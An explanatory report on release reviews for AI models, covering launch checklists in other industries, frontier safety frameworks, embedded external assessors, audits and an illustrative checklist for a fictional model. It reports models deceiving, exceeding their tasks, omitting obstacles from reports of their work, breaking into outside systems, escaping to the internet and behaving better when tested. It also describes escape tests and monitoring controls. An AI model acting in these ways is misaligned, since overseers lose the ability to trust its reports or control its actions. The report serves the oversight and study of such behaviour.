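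AWS teams start a new review when they propose a new service, a new feature or an architecture change, according to AWS's *Gaining adoption*. They also review the full service at least once a year, partly to confirm that nothing has changed. Alder's developer could go further by recording the snapshot identifier, the classifier version and the list of tools with every checklist entry. Software could then mark an entry as expired as soon as any of these differed from what customers would get.

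People outside the company can judge whether a test result still applies to the released model only if the developer states which version was tested. Anthropic did so when it disclosed that Apollo Research's tests of Claude Opus 4 used an early snapshot. If it had written only that Apollo tested "Claude Opus 4", readers could not have known that the results came from a different version.

### Launch reviews at software companies

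Google counts any new code that visibly changes an application as a launch, and sometimes makes 70 in a week. A few experienced engineers volunteered to review launches in the company's early years, and a full-time team took over in 2004. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, covers matters such as what happens when a machine dies or the network between two data centres fails. It also includes a warning, apparently based on a real incident, against crashing the mail servers by sending yourself email alerts.

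Google found that engineers avoid a process they consider too burdensome, so the team tried to keep the checklist short. At one point, adding a question required a vice president's approval. The team later asked for a good reason for every question, ideally a past launch disaster, and checked the list for obsolete items once or twice a year. Low-risk launches got an almost trivial list. A feature qualified if, for example, it needed no new server program and added less than 10% to traffic. By 2008 these launches made up 30% of reviews. But Google admits that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service had become a legend there.

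AWS bases its review questions on analyses of its own incidents, as its *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2022) explains. Teams assess themselves, but a specialist called an "Ops Champion" challenges their answers, according to AWS's *Iteration*. The checklist includes only risks serious enough to stop a launch. AWS also recommends linking each question to the incident that prompted it, so people can see why it is there.

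There is little evidence of how much these reviews help. AWS credits its reviews with "shorter, fewer, and smaller incidents" but gives no figures. Google does not compare outages with and without its reviews. In *Reliable Launches at Scale*, a talk about Google's process, Kirsch (2017) credits the common checklist with making review results reproducible, which is useful, although reviewers can also reproduce a mistake. Cusick lists faults that reviewers found at Wolters Kluwer but does not estimate how many would have caused trouble or how many the reviewers missed.

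In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA, a research programme on software delivery, reports that it looked for a link between formal outside approval and fewer failed changes and found no evidence of one. Its 2019 report, as quoted by the software company Redgate, suggests that extra approvals may even do harm, because they slow the process down and lead teams to release larger, riskier batches of changes less often.

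DORA relies largely on surveys, and companies may add approvals because their systems already fail often. Approval is also a broad category that includes managers signing a form without checking the system. Still, the finding is a good reason for Alder's developer not to put a new model, a less strict classifier and a web browser into one release. If it introduced them one at a time, fewer test results would become invalid at once, and staff could more easily tell what had caused a problem.

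### Building sites and nuclear laboratories

A large building takes longer than a model release and involves more specialists. Gawande (2010), in *The Checklist Manifesto*, describes a visit to a 32-storey project in Boston, where the construction schedule amounted to one long checklist. People from sixteen trades draw up such a schedule, and subcontractors and other independent experts check it for errors and gaps. The Boston schedule assigned each task a day and marked in red the steps that others depended on. Supervisors reported finished tasks, and the project executive posted a new printout at least once a week.

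This suits a release review better than a cockpit card does, because it shows who is waiting for whom and changes with the work. On Alder's schedule, the extra training would push back every test that needed the final snapshot, and everyone could see the conflict with day 15.

Gawande's evidence for the method is that buildings rarely fail. *Book Notes*, a set of notes on his book, quotes him citing a study that found about 20 serious building failures a year in the United States, a rate below 0.00002%. But buildings also have codes, inspectors and safety margins, and Gawande does not compare sites that use these schedules with sites that don't, so we can't tell from the low rate how much the schedules contribute.

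The nuclear laboratories' guide is for "knowledge workers", who include scientists, programmers and managers. Their mistakes go into calculations and procedures, and do harm later when someone relies on that work. Safety staff normally look for critical steps, which they define as actions that cause immediate, irreversible and intolerable harm if done wrong. Few office tasks qualify, so the guide concentrates on actions whose consequences are delayed and recoverable. Most of Alder's review is work of this kind, although publishing the weights by mistake would count as a critical step.

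Several of the tools are simple. One reviewer checks the arithmetic, while another asks whether it was the right calculation and what is missing from it. Staff listen for phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" and "we've always done it this way", which suggest someone is making an assumption. People reviewing important work put up a do-not-disturb sign. Petrowski and colleagues draw on the Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) and on their coworkers' experience. They support the tools with examples of past errors rather than measured effects.

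### Judgement, gaming and small numbers

A checklist can require experts to discuss a problem that calls for judgement. On the Boston project, rainwater pooled against the building's concrete core, as if the upper floors were tilting inwards. The lead structural engineer thought the core had settled early and the floors would level out as the building grew heavier. The construction schedule had no item for this, but Gawande describes a second list at the site, the "submittal schedule", which set out which experts had to speak to one another, about what and by what date. The engineer could form his own view, but he had to discuss it with the others and agree on what to do.

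Alder's list could likewise require the statistician and the head of the safeguards team to discuss, by day 5, whether the 2,000 requests are a fair sample of attacks. They may still reach the wrong conclusion, or meet without saying anything useful, but somebody will at least have considered the question before the release lead signs.

People may also learn to satisfy the checklist items without doing the work behind them. If engineers know the 2,000 requests, they can train Alder to refuse those and little else. The safeguards team can guard against this by keeping a second set of requests hidden from the engineers.

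Paperwork needs a different way to check that people have read it. Gawande describes a Van Halen contract that included, among pages of technical requirements, a clause requiring promoters to provide a bowl of M&M's backstage with every brown one removed. If the band's singer, David Lee Roth, found a brown M&M, he assumed the promoter had not read the contract properly, and the band checked the whole production. In Colorado, the promoter had missed the weight requirements, and the staging would have fallen through the arena floor. This test works only while promoters do not know the clause's purpose. Roth's account also omits how many promoters removed the brown M&M's but still made mistakes with the stage.

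Random checks still work when everyone knows about them. Suppose Alder's list has 50 entries and a reviewer picks five at random to verify from the original logs. If ten entries are false, the reviewer has a 69% chance of picking at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 10%. Random checks are therefore good at exposing careless habits, but someone should verify the few critical items every time.

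The objection that developers release too few models to learn whether a checklist works is harder to answer. Suppose one release in five goes seriously wrong without a checklist and one in ten with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a conventional statistical test, researchers would need about 200 releases with a checklist and 200 without. A developer with four releases a year would take a century to reach that total. Google makes the related point that a company launching a product every three years does not need a detailed launch process, because most of the process would be out of date by the next launch and the company would never gain enough experience to refine it.

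Developers can learn from more than their own failed releases. AWS's *The ORR tool* recommends writing questions about real incidents, near misses, and failures that have not happened but worry people. A developer can also count events that are more frequent than failed releases, such as planted errors that its reviewers find or missing steps that the checklist reveals on each internal snapshot. These counts show whether reviewers find errors, which is not quite the same as whether releases become safer.

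Google has also had checklists that no longer fit the product. Before Android, it had little experience with phone software, where it could not fix faults within hours as it could on its own servers. Its reviewers asked mobile specialists which questions still applied, and focused on the purpose of each question rather than its exact wording. An item such as "the snapshot we tested is the one we are releasing" will still make sense after Alder's developer replaces its servers, but an instruction to check the log on a particular machine will not.

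## How AI developers review a model before release

In the Alder example, one release lead decides and a single number can stop the release. Real frameworks cover more risks and usually leave more to judgement. The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the twelve frameworks companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The table below draws on that study to show what four developers promised.

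| Developer | What staff check | Who reviews it, and on what evidence | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the safeguards against each | A Safety Advisory Group reads a capabilities report and a safeguards report | OpenAI's leadership, whose decision the board can reverse |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Dangerous capabilities, at set intervals of time and computing power, and safeguards | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer read similar reports, with feedback from staff and sometimes outsiders | The same two people |
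| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, AI research and loss of control | Unnamed reviewers assess test results and safety cases | Not stated beyond "appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| Amazon | Whether the model exceeds a critical capability threshold, and whether it still does with safeguards | The testing team reports any excess to the head of model development, the chief security officer and lawyers | Senior leaders |

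At OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, senior managers who are also responsible for the company's revenue decide whether to release a model. One of the three people who receive Amazon's report runs the team that built the model. OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations, and the company's leaders can decide without them.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with a third version, which no longer commits the company to pause on its own if its safeguards fall short. It still paused the general release of new advanced models that November, so a developer may do more than its policy promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI still used the framework's "High" and "Critical"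 thresholds when it released a model that November.

Developers use both test scores and opinion to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. Staff had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. "Cannot rule out" is a useful standard because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat the model as safe. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, by contrast, had to prove that it was unsafe.

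### Scores for challenge and audit

The December 2025 study came from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Its researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded "we may consider" scored lower than those worded "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for most criteria, a second did it for those on governance, and two others reviewed all the scores. The median framework scored 18% overall, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%.

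Four of the criteria concern who decides on a release and who can question the decision.

| Developer | Procedure for go/no-go decisions | Staff who can challenge managers | Internal audit | Board committee on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | At least 50% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 75% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less |

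The frameworks are much clearer about how a company makes the decision than about who may challenge it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. Even Microsoft's framework left it unclear whether auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff had followed the procedure.

Companies made stronger promises about outside audits. Anthropic scored 75% for a third-party compliance review about once a year, though the review would cover only whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI scored 50% for outside tests of its security and safeguards. But all twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

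These scores measure documents, and what a company does in practice can be better or worse. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. A company can also earn a high score for a badly designed process, because the researchers checked whether a commitment existed but could not test its quality. The standard is also debatable. It comes from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues described earlier, and Campos and Papadatos co-wrote both that framework and this study. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study includes the reasoning behind each score, so readers can check it, but a different standard would change the ranking. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives them 20% and 21%.

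### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more inclined than earlier models to deceive and to exceed what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

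OpenAI blocked Alder's launch because of how the model behaved, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o update. A review that only checked what Alder was able to do against a list of capability thresholds would have let a model like this through.

The case is good evidence that an internal review can stop a valuable product, but it provides little evidence of how reliably reviews do so. A company can announce one cancelled release without revealing how many other models came close to the limit and were still released. In its public explanations, OpenAI also doesn't say how far the model fell short, or whether someone had written down the required score before the tests.

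OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's complaints about GPT-6.1 was how it reported its work to users. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1. However, these results don't show which test GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed.

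Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and would have borne the cost of delay. It decided against its own commercial interest this time, but someone less cautious, or a company closer to running out of money, might not. However, OpenAI's staff had the test results, and an outsider making the decision without them would have had little reason to object to the launch.

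### Reviews during training

A review just before release also comes too late for some problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, running on an unreleased model, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

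Apollo gives three reasons for starting reviews earlier and making them broader. A model can do harm while the developer's staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. This last problem seems to be growing, since OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo sells evaluations, so it benefits if developers accept its argument, but the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument.

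On 29 September, the day after it confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several practices that would fit easily on a checklist. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. Staff should store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter. Developers should track how often models notice they are being tested, and set levels at which training has to stop. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically.

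OpenAI also wants developers to make a safety case for training. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. By November OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Under this process, the developer of Alder would have to argue, long before the 15-day review began, that its containment and monitoring were good enough.

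The three stages need different safety arguments. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's behaviour, so the argument depends on isolating it. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated system. These tests are stronger evidence of isolation than a configuration file, but they rely on the attacking models to find the gaps, and those models may overlook the same route as the model in training. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it needs access to more systems, so the argument must depend more on the model's behaviour and on live monitoring.

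An incident on 20 September shows the value of being able to stop training or testing partway through. A model in training exploited a fault in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch.

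The results of an early review go out of date sooner than those of a later one, because further training can change the behaviour that the safety case described. OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. An early review is therefore additional work, and developers still need to do the full review before release.

It is also unclear how independent the new reviews are. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording does not specify who chooses which decisions the group sees.

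### Three degrees of independence

Reviewers differ most in who decides what they may see. Those closest to the work are other teams in the company, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Amazon's testing team and Alder's policy team. They can ask the engineers directly and usually know which questions matter, but they work for the same employer and often share its assumptions. OpenAI's board committee is less involved in the work and can reverse a decision, though it depends on the company's staff for most of what it knows.

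An outside evaluator with limited access works for a different employer but sees only what the developer agrees to show. Apollo's test of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 was this kind of check, as was the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by two people from METR and one from another research group. The three investigators had two days at OpenAI's offices at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so each investigator would have had to read about 3,900 a day to cover them all. Instead, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, described as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More time would have improved this check at least as much as more independence.

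An outside body with its own access to non-public evidence does not need the developer's permission to see each item. The FDA's drug reviewers have nearly this kind of access, since they can see patients' data and visit trial sites. Such a body could ask for the records of a model that the developer would rather not discuss, though it would need staff who could understand the records.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

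In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company. They include Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire, which examines the calculations inside them.

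| Assessor | What it will examine | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
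| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides on any request for further access. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's employees use. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

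The same terms include protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so that readers can see the gaps in the review and won't mistake them for evidence that no problem was found. The board committee will receive the complete report.

Apollo has similar rights. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its limits an essential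 part of the agreement.

Critics focus on the limits on assessors' conversations with staff. OpenAI keeps a list of employees with whom assessors may have substantive discussions, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI first. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an engineer who knows that one kind of training task bypasses the usual grading code may be the only person who could tell an assessor to look there, but may hesitate to speak if the company has to be told first.

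OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. Some of the limits have legitimate reasons, since the assessors will see trade secrets and information that could help an attacker. But a developer could protect these with confidentiality agreements and still let assessors choose whom to interview.

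What the four assessments cover matters as much as the access. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, which makes its work the most independent of the four in method, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Thezvi points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to a specialist's help than to an audit.

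All four assessments are therefore outside evaluations with limited access, though they go further than a few days with a finished model. They are also poorly timed for stopping a particular launch. Transluce's six-week assessment began after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or the board committee, but its terms include no stated power to delay a release. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.

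### Levels of assurance

A reader who sees "independently assessed" can't tell whether the assessor spent six days or four months, or who chose the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale to make this clear. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only employees use and how managers make safety decisions.

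Brundage and colleagues' scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The researchers consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine risks across the organisation. The researchers recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

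OpenAI's embedded assessments probably fall between the first two levels of the scale, though the boundaries between levels are debatable. They involve more internal evidence than a test of a finished model, but each covers a narrow subject, and nobody combines the four into a judgement of the company.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list the conditions under which they hold, and to expire automatically when one of those conditions changes. An expiry rule for Alder's checklist entries would apply the same remedy. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers, and paying auditors in ways that do not make them depend on the company they examine. OpenAI's protocols already include rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

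The proposal rests on comparisons with other industries, not trials of AI audits, so nobody knows how many errors a second-level audit would find that a first-level one would miss. Several of its many authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have relevant experience but also something to gain. They acknowledge that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and propose a separate body to inspect the auditors.

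### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly required developers to have a documented process and to follow it. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that also cover the models they use internally. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, according to SaferAI's study. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

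Under the California rule, a company that promises to "act as appropriate" takes on much less legal risk than one that promises to halt a release above a certain failure rate. The fine could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks unless regulators also say how specific a framework must be.

The European criteria seem to have led OpenAI to document more. In May 2026 it published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons. It also covers input from outside experts and who is responsible for managing risk. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation and that some internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

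The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord may therefore already have had some effect.

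### What outsiders cannot see

Published frameworks describe reports and committees but don't show the lists that engineers work from, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI or Amazon has an item like "the snapshot we tested is the one we are releasing". Such an item may exist without being public, just as every airline has a checklist for its crews that few passengers have read. Developers have some reason to keep their lists private, because a list of tests would help someone train a model to pass them.

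Disagreement inside the company is harder for outsiders to see and matters more. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised against a release and the leadership went ahead, the system card could describe every test accurately without mentioning the advice. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 is public only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Outsiders don't know how many similar warnings other developers have received, or how many were false alarms.

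Outsiders sometimes learn more after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested this allegation. If the case proceeds, the state may obtain internal records that no voluntary assessor has seen, but those records would be about models that OpenAI has already built and used.

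Without publishing its tests, a developer could state in each system card whether the advisory group recommended the release, whether any reviewer dissented, and whether leadership overruled either. Two or three sentences could disclose a disagreement like the FDA's over aducanumab, and advisers would know in advance that readers would learn if leadership had overruled them.

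## A release checklist worked through

AI developers keep their engineers' working lists private, but research groups and government bodies have published checklists for developers to use. Alder's developer could borrow from these, although some include items that no evidence could settle.

### Published checklists

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first released in 2023, includes a checklist for companies that offer a frontier model without releasing its weights. One of its baseline practices is to "implement comprehensive cybersecurity standards at the start of the development". Reviewers could honestly disagree about whether a company has done this, and the checklist has no space for evidence. It is addressed to the company as a whole, so no particular person is responsible for answering. The organisation expanded the guidance after public comment but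 gives no results from testing it.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy with blanks for the developer to fill in. The developer enters a score limit for each test, and its model must score below every limit. For example, human experts get 79% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, so the developer would enter a figure well below that. Once the limits are filled in, anyone with the test results can check whether the model is below them. The developer also names the staff responsible, the committee that approves changes and the outside auditor. The template suits companies whose models are well behind the leaders, and METR warns that its measures for more advanced models may be inadequate. It is an example to adapt and includes no results from a company that has used it.

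*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how fully a developer reports its tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons. Using only the published report, a reader marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. One criterion is whether the report specifies the exact version of the model tested. The researchers chose narrower questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, over vague ones, such as how a test was developed. Five people tried a late draft on two reports, and the researchers clarified the wording in response.

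The answers still require some judgement. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM, which they had helped to write, to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of them each scored most of the tests independently, then all three met to settle their differences, voting on a few.

The details of a test also matter, because an easier format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI's report gave its o3 model and the earlier o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in an easier format with one right answer per question. When the test's makers ran the harder format they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusions.

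The checklist with the most evidence behind it is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). It is for people who build or use tests in which a model carries out a task, such as fixing software. Each item scores one point or zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular tests and found faults in the tasks of seven, faults in the scoring of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. One test, τ-bench, included impossible tasks and counted doing nothing as success on them. A program that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than a program built on GPT-4o.

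Zhu and colleagues then used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability. The test had counted one type of attack as successful if a particular command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run. Correcting the faults they found reduced the overestimate of models' performance by 33 percentage points. The checklist clearly helps find real faults, but nobody knew how many the tests contained, so nobody can tell from these results what share its users would miss. Researchers can also use the checklist to assess their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) answers it in two paragraphs and names one main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

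Governments have published more advice than checklists. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US and the UK, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises outside evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version and settings alongside their logs. A developer could easily turn this advice into yes-or-no items, but the guidance doesn't cover safeguard tests or how to interpret results. It also leaves open which practices an evaluator with few resources should put first, and gives no figures for how many mistakes the practices prevent.

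Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a template of concrete questions for developers about safeguards, based on its experience of testing models. NIST has drafted a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's method may suit Alder's developer for planning tests, but the release lead needs a short list of facts to confirm before signing.

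### A list for Alder

The list below is an illustration that nobody has used, and a real developer would need different items. The "release snapshot" is the copy of Alder that the public will get, and the "release list" is the company's record of which snapshot that is.

| Item | Required evidence | Expires when | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test machines cannot reach the internet | Time and result of a connection attempt from each machine, to a server that an office computer can reach | A run ends, or anyone changes a machine or network rule | No cyberattack test starts while any attempt succeeds |
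| 2. Capability tests used the release snapshot with safeguards off | Snapshot identifier and safeguard settings from the server log | Alder gets more training or a new tool | No release on results from an earlier snapshot |
| 3. The 2,000 harmful requests went to the release snapshot with safeguards on | Snapshot identifier and classifier version from the server log | Alder gets more training, a new classifier or a new tool | No release unless both match the release list |
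| 4. The scorer is not missing harmful answers | Hand marks for 200 random answers that it scored as harmless | The scorer or the answers change | If a reader finds a harmful answer, people mark all 2,000 before release |
| 5. At most 20 of the 2,000 answers are harmful | A recount from the saved answers | Item 3 or 4 expires | No release above 20 |
| 6. Every planned behaviour test has a result | A snapshot identifier beside each result | Alder gets more training or new standing instructions | No release with a blank or an earlier snapshot |
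| 7. Every concern from a tester has a reply | The testers' own notes and the written replies | A tester raises a new concern | No release until the release lead has answered each one |
| 8. Only approved accounts can read the weights | The storage system's access list, and a failed attempt from another account | Anyone copies the file or changes the accounts | No release while any other account can read them |

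Staff complete item 1 before each cyberattack test and the rest on days 13 and 14. The next table shows who does the checking. The second checker works alone and beforehand sees only what the last column lists.

| Item | Procedure | First checker | Second checker | What the second checker may see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internet access | Read-do | Capabilities engineer | Network engineer | The list of machines |
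| 2. Capability tests | Flow-then-check | Capabilities engineer | Security engineer | The dates of the tests |
| 3. Snapshot for the requests | Flow-then-check | Safeguards engineer | Server engineer | The date of the test |
| 4. Scorer | Read-do | Safeguards engineer | Specialist in the subject of the requests | The 200 answers, without any marks |
| 5. Harmful answers | Flow-then-check | Safeguards engineer | Statistician | The saved answers and the scoring rule |
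| 6. Behaviour tests | Flow-then-check | Behaviour researcher | Clinical psychologist | The planned tests and the conversations, without scores |
| 7. Testers' concerns | Read-do | Policy analyst | Clinician | The testers' notes, without the replies |
| 8. Access to the weights | Read-do | Security engineer | Server engineer | The file's name and the approved accounts |

The sample size of 200 for checking the scorer is based on the 1% limit. If 1% of the answers scored as harmless were actually harmful, a random sample of 200 would include at least one harmful answer 87% of the time. The 50 answers that Alder's engineers usually read would include one only about 40% of the time.

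### First run: a result from the wrong snapshot

On day 13, the safeguards team finishes its second test with 12 harmful answers. The engineer believes the server was running snapshot B, the one on the release list, and writes "B" for item 3 without opening the log. The next morning a server engineer, who knows only the date of the test, looks up which snapshot was running and writes "A". Because the entries disagree, the policy team does not pass the list to the release lead.

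The two engineers open the log together and confirm that it covers the right run. Someone had restarted the server before the test, and it loaded the older file. The recount of harmful answers is therefore invalid too, although the statistician's arithmetic was correct. The team repeats the test on B that afternoon and gets 31 harmful answers, or 1.55%. The extra training that made Alder more willing to answer medical questions has also made it more willing to answer harmful ones. Under the stop rule, the release lead cannot sign on day 15.

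Engineers correct the training and produce snapshot C. Staff have to repeat items 2 to 6 and item 8 on the new snapshot, so the release lead postpones the release by two weeks.

The safeguards engineer could have caught the mistake alone by copying the identifier from the log, as the item requires. The second checker helped because the engineer did not follow the instructions. An outside reader using STREAM would probably have missed the mistake, because the developer's report would have named snapshot B as the version tested and the reader would have had no server log to compare it with.

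### Second run: the wrong threat model

Two weeks later, snapshot C gives 9 harmful answers to the 2,000 requests. Both checkers use the required evidence to confirm every checklist item, and their entries match.

But the *threat model*, the safeguards team's account of who might use Alder to cause harm and how, is wrong. The team assumed that a user who meant harm would ask for something dangerous. Each of the 2,000 requests is therefore a single message that Alder ought to refuse, such as one asking for a script to trick pensioners out of their savings.

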